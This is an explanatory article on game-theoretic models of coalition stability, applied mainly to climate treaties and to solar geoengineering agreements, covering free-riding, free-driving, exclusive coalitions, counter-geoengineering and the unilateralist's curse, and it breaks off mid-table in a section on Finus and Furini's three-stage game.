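# Coalition stability when one party can take a powerful step alone

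## What makes an agreement stable, and what a unilateral step changes

Coalition stability is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It concerns agreements that no outside authority can enforce. States are sovereign, so any of them can stay out of a treaty, sign it and later leave, or sign it and quietly break its terms. An agreement is stable when no member gains by leaving or cheating and no outsider gains by joining. Economists developed much of the theory for pollution treaties in the early 1990s.

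In a pollution treaty, a country that acts alone pays a lot and changes little. A *unilateral step*, by contrast, is an action that one party can take and afford alone and that has large effects on everyone. The main example worked out in detail is solar geoengineering, which means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Developing very capable AI systems is the main example in which the step also puts the party that takes it ahead of everyone else.

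### Some game theory

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Even a poor outcome can meet this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example in which two players get 10 each if both pick one option, 1 each if both pick the other, and nothing if their choices differ. Both picking the poor option is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone.

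The *prisoner's dilemma* is a game whose only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than they could have been. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran it as an experiment in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each player either cooperates or defects. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
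|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

A fine of 2 on every defector would solve this problem, since defecting would then yield 2 or −1, while cooperating yields 3 or 0. Two firms can write such a fine into a contract, and a court will collect it. States have no court that can enforce a fine this way. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept the punishment. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, concludes that agreements between states have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it in its own interest to keep them.

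The *trust dilemma*, also called the assurance game or the stag hunt, looks similar but works quite differently. Two hunters can take a stag together, or either can go off alone and catch a hare.

| Trust dilemma | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting the stag together is now an equilibrium, since a hunter who breaks away gets 3 instead of 4. Hunting hares separately is also an equilibrium. Neither hunter wants to exploit the other; each only has to worry that the other will leave. A hunter should be more than 75 percent sure of his partner before he goes for the stag, because a 75 percent chance of 4 is worth the same as the certain 3 from a hare. The required confidence rises quickly with more partners. If the hunt needs ten people and one absentee ruins it, each hunter has to be about 97 percent sure of each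 of the other nine, assuming they decide independently.

So it matters which of the two games the parties are in. In a trust dilemma, a party needs only good enough evidence that the other side will cooperate to have reason to cooperate too. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even certainty about this does not help, because each party still does better by defecting.

Players can also try to change each other's incentives with threats. A threat deters only if the party making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Nash equilibrium does not require this, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. *Subgame perfection* adds the requirement that each player's plan be its best choice from every point the game could reach, including points the players don't expect to reach. In a game with a last move, one can find such plans by reasoning backwards from that move.

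The steel dispute of 2002 and 2003, described in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), shows how a credible threat can work. The United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The organization's rules then allowed the European Union to respond with its own tariffs. The EU chose politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus fruit, and planned to start the tariffs in December 2003, less than a year before a US presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date, so the EU never had to impose its own.

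### Joining an agreement and keeping it

The parties that have joined an agreement form a *coalition*. It is *internally stable* if no member would do better outside, and *externally stable* if no outsider would do better inside. Write S(k) for the payoff of each member (signatory) when the coalition has k members, and N(k) for the payoff of each outsider. A coalition of k is stable if

S(k) ≥ N(k − 1) and N(k) ≥ S(k + 1).

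A member thinking of leaving a coalition of k members has to consider what outsiders will get once the coalition has shrunk to k − 1 and adjusted its behaviour, rather than what they get now. A *universal agreement*, which includes everyone, has no outsiders, so it only needs to pass the internal test.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues. They amount to a Nash equilibrium in membership decisions and share the usual weakness of that concept. If no country has joined, a single country that signs up changes nothing, because cooperation requires at least two members. An empty treaty is therefore always an equilibrium, as *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) notes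 in a footnote.

Leaving an agreement is different from cheating on it, and the literature distinguishes *participation* (joining) from *compliance* (keeping the terms after joining). The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped industrialized countries' emissions, failed on both counts. The United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it and promised to bring emissions 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by Barrett's figures, its 2005 emissions were 30 percent above that target.

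Most models address only one of these problems. Membership models assume that whoever joins will comply. Compliance models assume that a coalition has already formed and test whether threats can keep its members compliant. Finus considers this a limitation of the field. It seems tolerable for national emissions, which build up over years, but it is harder to accept for a step that a member could prepare in secret while still in the coalition.

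### The treaty game with ten equal countries

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, and Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, are the papers from which the modern theory of treaty membership starts. Barrett's later report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, contains a version small enough to work by hand. There are ten identical countries, and each chooses a level of effort q, for instance a cut in emissions. All of them benefit from the total effort Q, but each pays for its own. In simplified units (the report's effort figures divided by 40 and its payoffs by 400), each country gets

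Q − q²/2.

One more unit of effort brings a country a benefit of 1 and an extra cost of q, its current effort, so a country that thinks only of itself stops at q = 1. Ten such countries produce a total of 10, and each gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. A coalition of k members maximizes their joint payoff, and one more unit is worth k to them together, so each member supplies k. In the universal agreement, every country supplies 10, the total is 100, and each gets 100 − 50 = 50.

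| Members (k) | Total effort | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | Payoff of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

Suppose one country leaves the universal agreement. It cuts its effort from 10 to 1, which saves it 49.5. The other nine remain in a coalition, and each cuts its effort from 10 to 9. Total effort falls by 18, and so does the leaver's benefit. Leaving therefore raises its payoff by 31.5, to 81.5.

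The same sum for a coalition of any size gives a saving of (k² − 1)/2 and a loss of 2(k − 1), so the net gain from leaving is

(k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

A member's net gain from leaving is zero in a coalition of three and positive in a coalition of four or more. The saving from leaving grows with the square of the coalition's size, while the loss grows only in proportion to it, which is why large coalitions break up. The formula does not include the number of countries in the world, so the largest stable coalition would still be three even with two hundred countries.

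In a coalition of three, each member gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, so none has a reason to leave. An outsider gets 15.5 and would get only 14 as the fourth member. A coalition of two also passes both tests, but only because an outsider would get the same payoff whether or not it became the third member, and Barrett assumes that it joins in that case. The coalition of three raises the combined payoff of the ten countries from 95 to 143. Full cooperation would raise it to 500, so the treaty achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain.

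If a member leaves, the others punish it by each reducing their effort by one unit. This threat is credible because the reduction is then in their own interest, but it is weak. A much harsher threat would be to abandon the treaty as soon as anyone left. The leaver would then get 9.5, far less than the 50 it gets by staying, so the universal agreement would hold. But the other nine would also get only 9.5 each if they abandoned the treaty, against 41.5 each if they carried on without the leaver. The leaver knows they would carry on, so the threat fails the test of subgame perfection.

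Some economists nevertheless assume that any departure destroys the whole agreement, and Grabisch and colleagues explain that this assumption is why that branch of the literature predicts universal agreements. In 2006, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis took a middle position, in which a country considering leaving looks ahead to who would leave after it. Applied to the table above, this makes a coalition of five stable. If one member left, a second would follow, because a coalition of four is unstable, and the first would end up outside a coalition of three with 15.5, less than the 17.5 it already had. A coalition of eight is stable by the same reasoning. A coalition of ten is not, since the first member to leave would end up outside a coalition of eight with 65.5. Foresight therefore helps, but on these numbers it does not produce universal agreement.

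The exact figure of three should not be taken very seriously, because it depends on the shape of the cost and benefit curves. The FAO report lists other shapes for which the stable coalition has no members, two members, or anything from none to all. A less precise and more discouraging result holds across these shapes. The model allows a large coalition among many countries only where cooperation would achieve little anyway. The problem remains when countries differ. In a 2013 model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, the large stable coalitions consist of countries that contribute little.

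Real treaties often have far more than three members. Nearly every state belongs to the UN climate convention of 1992, and compliance with it is perfect, but Barrett points out that it does not require anyone to cut emissions. Wide membership without required cuts is roughly what the model predicts. In his 1994 paper, Barrett also analyzed a second model, in which countries play the game repeatedly and can use only punishments they would not later agree to call off. He reached much the same conclusion about how little treaties can do.

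Carraro and Siniscalco showed that payments among countries, funded from the gains of cooperation, can bring more members into a coalition, and sometimes all of them, but only if some countries can commit in advance. Grabisch and colleagues found in a worked example that a charge for leaving can also make the stable coalition larger. Someone would have to collect that charge, however, and there is no court to enforce it.

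### When one party can act alone

The problem in the ten-country game is *free-riding*, where each country benefits from the others' effort without contributing its share, so the world gets too little of something good.

A cheap step that affects everybody produces nearly the opposite problem, which Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls *free-driving*. The party that wants the most of the step takes it and sets the outcome for everyone, so the world gets too much of it. The others may suffer *collateral damage*, which is harm the step does to them, whether or not it also harms the party that takes it. Weitzman's example is solar geoengineering. He cites a cost of roughly eight billion dollars a year, which any determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford.

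This changes how much an incomplete agreement can achieve. In the ten-country game, a treaty with nine members still produces 82 of the 100 units of effort that all ten would have supplied. But a *restraint agreement*, whose members promise not to take a step or to take it more slowly, may achieve nothing with nine members out of ten, because the tenth can take the step on everyone's behalf. Free-driving is the easier problem in another respect, because nobody has to divide up a large bill. Weitzman blames quarrels over the bill for much of the difficulty of emission treaties.

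In a *race*, the step also puts its taker ahead of the rest, and it can leave the parties that keep their word worse off than if there had been no agreement. By contrast, when one country leaves the universal pollution treaty, the other nine do worse than before but still get 41.5 each, far more than the 9.5 they would have had without any treaty. The philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a race, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the name of foul dealing, is disarmament. Everyone is better off if all disarm than if none do, but a lone holdout can subjugate the others, who would have done better to keep their weapons. In every two-player prisoner's dilemma, the lone cooperator does worse than under mutual defection (0 rather than 1 in the table above), so the difference between a free-rider and a racer only appears with three or more parties.

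In a race, unlike in the treaty game, a party may therefore take the step out of fear, with no wish to win, because it suspects that someone else is about to. Thomas Hobbes based his case for government on this kind of reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that it requires only some doubt about whether the other side will keep its bargain, not malice.

A race is a prisoner's dilemma if the parties would rather win alone than have everybody hold back, and a trust dilemma if they would rather everybody held back. A party that prefers to win alone will defect even if it fully trusts the others. A party that thinks the step is too dangerous even for the winner would rather hold back, as long as the others do too.

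Results about free-riding and free-driving may not all hold in a race, and it is not obvious whether a race makes an agreement more or less stable. The temptation to leave is larger, because the leaver can win something at the others' expense besides escaping its own burden under the agreement. But the others' threat to abandon the agreement if one party leaves, which failed in the ten-country game, may succeed here. Nine countries that lose a partner in a pollution treaty prefer to carry on without it, whereas parties that see a rival break away may well prefer to start racing themselves, since holding back alone is the worst position. Their threat is then credible, but it still deters nobody if they notice the departure too late or if the leaver is by then too far ahead to catch.

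The outsiders' position may also change. Outsiders do better than members under a pollution treaty (15.5 against 11.5 in the stable coalition of three), so they have little reason to join. A *joint-development agreement*, whose members take the step together and share the results, could put outsiders at a disadvantage and might attract parties that would never join a pollution treaty.

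## Models of agreements on who may use the cheap option

Solar geoengineering would imitate the cooling effect of large volcanic eruptions. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it threw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed particles that reflected sunlight back into space. The Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5°C over the next year or two and then returned to its earlier temperature. A fleet of modified high-altitude aircraft could form similar particles and block about 1 percent of incoming sunlight. Weitzman cites an estimate that offsetting the heating projected for this century in this way would cost eight billion dollars a year. Cutting emissions enough to do the same would cost far more. No country has such a fleet yet. The particles might damage the ozone layer and change regional rainfall, and they would not reduce ocean acidification.

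Countries would disagree about how much cooling to do because they start from different climates. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) gives an example based on research that found economic growth to be fastest at an average temperature of around 13°C. After 3 degrees of warming, a country that averaged 16°C before industrialization would average 19°C, and one that averaged 10°C would average 13°C. If both want to be at 13°C, the hot country wants 6 degrees of cooling and the cold country wants none.

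### The free-driver model

In Weitzman's model, every country has a favourite level of cooling and can produce any amount for free. Each country's contribution adds to the total, so the country that wants the most cooling tops up the total to its own favourite level. This is the Nash equilibrium, because that country has what it wants and the others, who want less, cannot remove any cooling. Weitzman calls cooling a "gob", a mixture of good and bad, because the same amount helps some countries and harms others.

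Suppose there are three countries. A wants no cooling, B wants 1 degree and C wants 2 degrees. Each country's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets.

| Cooling | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

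If each country acts for itself, C sets the cooling at 2 degrees and the total loss is 5. The best common level is 1 degree, with a total loss of 2. But an agreement on 1 degree is not internally stable, because C can leave, raise the cooling to 2 degrees and reduce its own loss from 1 to 0.

In the pollution treaty, a country that left had to expect the others to reduce their efforts in response. C doesn't face this deterrent, because it can add enough to reach 2 degrees whatever A and B do after it leaves. Some larger pollution treaties were stable because countries foresaw further departures, but that foresight doesn't help here, because no sequence of departures leaves C worse off.

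In this example, a complete ban on the step would produce a total loss of 5, the same as free-driving. Weitzman notes more generally, in a footnote, that the free-driver's choice may be better for the world than no cooling. A restraint agreement that stops a free-driver is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

### Weitzman's voting rule

Weitzman proposes that countries vote on the level of cooling instead of each deciding alone. He assumes that a degree too much cooling does more harm than a degree too little, and that the ratio between the two harms is the same for everyone. He suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", a ratio of three to one. A world assembly, with votes in proportion to population, would then need three-quarters of the votes to raise the level of cooling but only one quarter to lower it.

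The three-quarters figure follows from the ratio. A slight increase in cooling harms each person who already has enough three times as much as it helps each person who wants more. The increase is therefore worthwhile only if those who want more outnumber the others by more than three to one, which means they hold over three quarters of the votes. Weitzman proves that, for any ratio, a majority of λ selects the level with the lowest total loss, where λ is the harm from a degree too much as a share of the combined harm from a degree too much and a degree too little.

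With equal populations, A, B and C have a third of the votes each. Under the three-quarters rule, A can block every increase and force the level down to zero. Zero is the right level on Weitzman's assumptions. If each degree too much has a weight of 3 and each degree too little has a weight of 1, the total loss is 3 at zero, 4 at one degree and 9 at two degrees. The squared losses in the table treat too much and too little alike, which is why their total is lowest at one degree. The right voting threshold therefore depends on how much worse too much is than too little, and countries will probably disagree about that too.

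The rule needs no payments between countries, which Weitzman considers its main attraction. But it assumes that C will obey the vote. Weitzman gives his assembly an executive arm that can penalize disobedience, but concedes that the proposal is almost surely naive because there are very few precedents for binding international votes. The rule is therefore a good one for a coalition that already includes everyone, but Weitzman does not show why C would join. Heyen and Tavoni (2024) raise the same difficulty in their review of this literature, *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering*.

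### Paying the free-driver to hold back

A and B could pay C to stay. C needs at least 1, which is what it would gain by leaving. If C left and set the level at 2, A's loss would rise by 3 and B's by 1, so together they could pay up to 4. Any payment between 1 and 4 leaves both C and the pair of A and B no worse off than under free-driving.

A 2023 model by Bakalova and Belaia, which Heyen and Tavoni describe, extends this to any number of countries. Cooling costs nothing, each country's losses grow with the square of the distance between the actual level of cooling and its favourite level, and a coalition sets the average of its members' favourite levels. Some members want more cooling than this and have to be paid not to produce it. Bakalova and Belaia find that the other members always gain enough from the agreement to cover these payments. The result holds under several changes to the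 model, including making cooling costly.

With a single free-driver, the other members can afford to pay it to stay in the agreement. The average level has the lowest total loss, so moving there from the free-driver's level reduces the others' losses by more than it increases the free-driver's. When several members would like to free-drive, each can threaten to leave and each needs its own payment, so it is less obvious that there is enough money for all of them.

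There is enough money in total, but the question of who pays is still open. B would prefer to leave the payment to A, because if B drops out, A and C still average 1 degree, which is what B wants. A has a better reason to pay. If A left and B and C carried on at 1.5 degrees, A's loss would rise from 1 to 2.25. A is therefore willing to pay up to 1.25 to remain in the agreement, and C will take part for 1. The agreement narrowly holds, but free-riding has returned over the payments, since B gets its favourite level without paying.

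The payments must also continue for as long as C could take the step. If the others can't observe how much cooling C wants, C has an incentive to exaggerate it. Heyen and colleagues leave payments out of their model because governments often find them politically unacceptable. Experimenters have since tried such payments in the laboratory.

### Could one country act against the major powers?

Weitzman claims that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could cool the planet "if unopposed", but there would be opposition. Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, consider it unlikely that a small actor could carry out and sustain a programme that harmed much of the world before the harmed powers intervened. The physics supports this view, because the particles stop working within a couple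 of years, as Pinatubo showed, and aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Opponents would therefore have a long *response window*, the time in which they can still respond before the step becomes decisive. They could impose trade sanctions or attack the airfields, and the cooling would then fade.

This is a good objection to the idea that a small, desperate state could set the world's temperature, but it is much weaker against a large state. *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, by Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues, assumes that only the United States, China, India and Brazil could develop and deploy the technology independently. Any of these four could still be a free-driver, and none would be easy to coerce.

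The objection also assumes that the opponents would act. Punishing C would harm them as well, so their threat may not be credible. When C sets the level at 2, B loses only 1 more than under the best agreement. If its share of the sanctions would add more than 1 to its loss, B will leave the punishment to A. Other countries may welcome the cooling and refuse to take part.

A country too weak to act alone can also look for partners, and this changes the problem a good deal.

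### Exclusive coalitions

Now suppose that any two of the three countries can take the step together and keep the third from interfering, but no country can do it alone. B and C could then set the level at 1.5 degrees, midway between their own favourites. Their combined loss would be 0.5, compared with 1 if they included A and all three agreed on 1 degree. Moving from 1 to 1.5 degrees raises B's loss by 0.25 but lowers C's by 0.75, so C can easily compensate B. A's loss rises from 1 to 2.25.

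A would very much like to join this coalition because its membership would lower the level, but B and C have strong reasons to keep A out. Members of a pollution treaty, by contrast, struggle to get outsiders to join.

Side payments no longer solve the problem. B and C can secure a combined loss of 0.5 without A, and A and B can do the same without C by setting the level at 0.5. A and C can secure a combined loss of 2 by setting the level at 1. A universal agreement can hold only if no pair would do better by itself, so the three pairs' combined losses can add up to at most 3. Since each country belongs to two pairs, the three countries' losses can add up to at most 1.5. But the lowest total they can reach is 2, so some pair will always gain by breaking away, however the payments are divided.

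Ricke and colleagues used climate model results to study this kind of coalition. In their game, as Heyen and Tavoni summarize it, each region wants to return its temperature and rainfall to their levels in the first decade of this century. Deployment is free, but only a coalition with enough power can deploy, where power might mean population, economic output or military strength. Members share the gains in proportion to their power, and bargaining starts again every decade. Ricke and colleagues compared a rule that lets anyone join with one that lets members turn applicants away.

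"Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation" (Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira, 2013) finds that regions gain by limiting a coalition to the fewest members that together have the power needed for deployment. New members are useful only until the coalition reaches that threshold, after which each one just adds another preference about the temperature. Such a coalition is not externally stable, meaning that outsiders would gain by joining, and it survives only because its members control admission.

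A coalition's members also have to be able to stop outsiders from deploying. Ricke and colleagues build this into the power threshold, because an outside country that could still deploy could add more cooling, leaving the coalition in control of only the minimum. Finus and Furini (2022) instead ask whether and how members of a climate agreement can keep non-members from deploying, in a model that also covers emission cuts. *SRM on the Table* (Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2023) keeps the power requirement in its simulations and lets coalitions decide on emission cuts as well.

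In Ricke and colleagues' game, countries bargain without considering past moves or long-term consequences. Heyen and Lehtomaa (2021), in *Solar geoengineering governance*, modeled countries that anticipate further departures from an agreement. In their worked example, three countries can deploy at no cost, cannot make side payments, and are each free to leave any agreement.

The outcome depends on the rules about who may deploy. When every country may do as it likes, the free-driver sets the temperature, as Weitzman predicted. When deployment needs a majority, the two countries that want the least cooling can form a lasting coalition against the third. They may accept temporary losses to form it, which they wouldn't do if they considered only their immediate payoffs. In the example above, A and B would hold the level near 0.5 and exclude C. A majority rule can therefore restrain the free-driver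 without every country joining the agreement, but only if C can't break the rule. That requires the same kind of enforcement that Weitzman's assembly needed.

Andreoni and colleagues are studying how bad it is for the rest of the world if a small coalition decides, using an economic model of 155 countries linked to a simplified climate model. Each coalition has up to four members, drawn from the twenty largest countries by output or population, and includes at least one of the four countries they consider able to act alone. There are 438,204 such coalitions. From a representative sample, they built 1,833 scenarios that vary the climate's response and the rules for spraying, among other things.

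The size of the coalition matters less than where its people live. Particles released in the northern hemisphere cool mainly the north and shift rainfall towards the southern tropics. A coalition of northern countries will tend to spray only in the north and do great damage elsewhere. Coalitions whose population is centred between the equator and 15 degrees north do best. Under these coalitions, the world loses no more income by 2100 than it would if emission cuts alone had limited warming to 1.5°C. Coalitions with two or more of the major powers also tend to do well, except those that pair the United States with China.

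In slides from the same project, *Identifying characteristics of effective geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni (2025) adds that a rule requiring equal spraying in both hemispheres removes much of the danger. Coalitions would then differ only in how much they spray. An agreement on how to spray may therefore be worth having even if countries can't agree on who does it.

All of these results are preliminary, and they cover what coalitions would do, not whether they would last. The stability analysis is unfinished. It will treat the four major powers differently from other members, because a major power that leaves can still act alone, while any other country that leaves loses access to the technology. Andreoni expects that the coalitions that are best for the world will tend to be less stable. The three-country example fits this expectation, since including A improves the combined result but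 leaves B and C worse off.

### Undoing the step

Weitzman assumed that nobody could undo another country's cooling. He notes that if undoing it were free, there would be no equilibrium, only "anarchy with an undefined outcome". The case where undoing it is possible but costly is more interesting.

Technology that would do this is called *counter-geoengineering*. A country could release a substance that makes the particles inert or makes them fall out of the sky sooner, or it could release greenhouse gases to warm the planet again. Neither method exists today. Heyen and Tavoni describe an early model by Parker and colleagues (2018) in which one country chooses whether to cool the planet and another chooses whether to counter the cooling. The second country would always counter, and the first prefers no cooling to cooling that is cancelled, so it chooses not to cool.

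Heyen and colleagues let two countries choose how much to cool the climate or counteract cooling, and they find that deterrence often fails. Each country pays for its own efforts, and the cost grows with the square of the effort. The countries may sign one of two treaties. Under a moratorium, neither country intervenes in the climate. Under joint deployment, they choose the amount of cooling that is best for both together and share the work.

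The following case uses the cost ratio and average preference from their illustrations. The hot country wants 4.5 degrees of cooling and the cold country wants half a degree of warming. Each country's loss is the square of the difference between the temperature change it gets and the one it wants, plus half the square of its own effort.

| Outcome | Hot country | Cold country | Net cooling | Hot country's loss | Cold country's loss | Total loss |
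|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-driving, no countering possible | cools 3.0 | does nothing | 3.0 | 6.8 | 12.3 | 19.0 |
| Clash | cools 5.8 | warms 4.2 | 1.6 | 25.2 | 13.2 | 38.5 |
| Moratorium | does nothing | does nothing | 0 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 20.5 |
| Joint deployment | cools 0.9 | cools 0.9 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 13.4 |

As long as countering is impossible, the hot country refuses both treaties, since it loses only 6.8 by acting alone. Once the cold country can counter, free-driving is no longer an equilibrium. The hot country cools by 3 degrees, the cold country cancels some of that cooling, and the hot country then does more, until both are spending heavily on efforts that mostly offset each other. The cold country loses more this way (13.2) than it did when it could not counter (12.3).

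But the prospect of the clash changes what the countries will sign. The clash would mean a loss of 25.2 for the hot country and 13.2 for the cold country, so both now prefer either treaty to it. The hot country wants joint deployment, and the cold country wants the moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that such disagreements end in the moratorium, because doing nothing is the status quo. In this case the moratorium leaves the world slightly worse off than free-driving did (20.5 against 19.0), although joint deployment would have made it much better off. Whether counter-geoengineering helps here therefore depends on an assumption about bargaining that the model does not explain.

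When the two countries disagree only moderately, they may sign no agreement. The cold country then needs to counter only a little to get close to the temperature it wants, so it prefers a mild clash to sharing the cost of a joint programme. Using their best estimates of costs and damages, Heyen and colleagues expect the clash only in a narrow range of cases. Without countering, they expect free-driving when the countries' preferred temperatures differ by more than about 0.8 degrees. A version with seven countries gives similar results.

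The outcome also depends on the cost of countering. Joint deployment has the best prospects when countering costs around five times as much as cooling, and a moratorium has the best prospects when countering costs around a fifth as much. If countering is extremely expensive, the threat to counter is not credible and the free-driver problem returns.

Lehmann (2023) argues in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* that early work exaggerated the free-driver problem because it ignored countering and sanctions. In his example, one side wants 2 degrees of cooling and the other wants 1 degree of warming. If both act, the temperature falls by only a third of a degree, after three units of effort. An agreement could reach the same temperature with a ninth of the effort, so both sides have good reason to agree.

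Lehmann has the two sides play repeatedly. If either breaks the agreement, both go back to fighting each other forever. He measures stability by how much a country has to care about the next period, compared with the present one, in order to keep its word. When the two sides want equal and opposite changes, his formulas reduce to

z / (3z + 2),

where z is how dangerous they believe geoengineering to be. At z = 1 a country has to give the next period only a fifth of the weight of the present one. At z = 10 it has to give it almost a third. Fear of the technology therefore makes the agreement less stable. This seems backwards at first, but countries that fear the technology will use little of it even if the agreement collapses, so the collapse is a milder punishment.

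Cooperation looks easy in these numbers partly because of two assumptions. The first is that both sides would continue a ruinous clash forever, even though both would gain by ending it. Barrett excluded this kind of punishment from his repeated treaty game. The second is that the other side always discovers a breach after one period. Lehmann himself warns that undetected breaches would radically change the incentives. In a related model by Bas and Mahajan (2020), which Heyen and Tavoni also review, cooperation becomes harder when countries can't tell who has intervened in the climate.

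### Agreeing on the goal and still acting too often

A unilateral step can go wrong even when all the parties want the same thing, because one of them misjudges the step. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose five parties can each act alone to take a step that would harm everyone. Each studies the question independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the step is good. The probability that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one gets it wrong and acts. With twenty parties, that chance rises to 88 percent. The party that acts is likely to be the one with the most optimistic estimate, so the step is taken on the group's worst judgment rather than its average one.

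An agreement to act only with enough support reduces this risk, but it can also block a good step. The table assumes that each party has a 10 percent chance of rejecting a good step.

| Parties that must approve | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that a good step does not |
|---|---|---|
| any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
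| all five | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving everyone a veto reverses the curse, since one member's mistaken objection can then block a good step. A supermajority rule makes sense if taking a bad step is worse than missing a good one, and Weitzman favors one for this reason.

The calculation holds only if the parties make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that someone acts falls towards 10 percent. Voting then helps much less, because the parties that should outvote the mistaken one have made the same mistake.

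Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that a party in this position be less willing to act on its own judgment when others could have acted and chose not to. A party that truly shares the others' goal gives up nothing it values by following this advice, so a restraint agreement can be stable here without payments or threats, which it could not be against C. A party is tempted to leave later, once it is sure that the other four are wrong. From the outside, a party that is honestly mistaken about the common good looks much like a free-driver that claims to serve it.

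## Models in which the threat of the cheap option supports or weakens another agreement

Even if a treaty covered only emission cuts, solar geoengineering would still affect the negotiations, because some country might start cooling the planet if the cuts fell short. This possibility could weaken the treaty, since cheap cooling makes expensive cuts seem less necessary. Economists call this effect moral hazard or crowding out. The possibility could also strengthen the treaty, if countries fear the side effects of another country's geoengineering enough to cut emissions until no country wants to use it.

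### How fear could hold an agreement together

In 2012, Adam Millard-Ball published a model in which fear of deployment makes a universal agreement stable. Finus and Furini (2022), in *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, build on his model and try to correct it. There are n identical countries. Each chooses its emission cuts q and later decides whether to deploy. Without deployment, a country gets bQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total of all cuts. This is the payoff from the ten-country game, except that b and c can take other values. If countries want to deploy, chance picks one of them to do it, and each country's payoff changes on average by

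(1/n)(g − Q) − ((n − 1)/n)d.

The country that deploys has a net gain of g − Q, where Q is the total cuts countries have already made, and each of the others suffers collateral damage of d. Once Q reaches g, deployment brings no net gain, so countries can prevent it by cutting enough.

Millard-Ball concluded that countries will make these extra cuts if the collateral damage is high enough, and that high collateral damage can keep every country in the agreement if a departure triggers deployment. By contrast, the largest stable coalition in the ten-country game had three members.

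### Would the others let it happen?

A simple extension of the ten-country game illustrates how much deployment must harm a country to deter it from leaving, though the extension does not come from any of these papers. Suppose some country will deploy if total cuts fall below 100, the amount the universal agreement produces. If one country leaves, the total falls to 82 and deployment follows. Without the threat, a country gains 31.5 by leaving, so the threat deters it only if deployment would reduce its payoff by at least 31.5.

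But the other nine can prevent deployment by each raising their cuts from 9 to 11, which returns the total to 100. This lowers each member's payoff from 41.5 to 39.5, so they will do it whenever deployment would reduce each member's payoff by more than 2. The leaver then gets 99.5, even more than before. For the threat to work, deployment would have to reduce the leaver's payoff by at least 31.5 and each remaining member's by no more than 2.

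Millard-Ball showed that the damage has to be large enough to deter a departure. Finus and Furini's main criticism is that he did not check that it was also small enough for the remaining members to let deployment happen.

They also object to how he calculated the gain from leaving. He assumed the remaining members would keep making the same cuts, whereas in a membership game they adjust to the smaller coalition. In the ten-country game, this mistake would put the gain at 40.5 instead of 31.5.

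### Finus and Furini's three-stage game

In Finus and Furini's version, countries first decide whether to join the agreement. Members then choose the cuts that are best for them jointly, while each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself. Finally, every country decides whether to deploy. It deploys if its own gain is positive, regardless of the damage to others, so the level of total cuts determines whether it deploys.

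The members can therefore end up in one of three situations. Their ordinary cuts may be enough to prevent deployment. If not, they can make extra cuts to prevent it, without help from outsiders, or they can let it happen. A coalition is held together by the difference between the situation with all its members and the situation after one leaves.

| With enough members | After one member leaves | Stable coalition |
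|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cuts prevent deployment | Ordinary cuts still prevent it | three members |
| Deployment happens | Deployment happens | three members |
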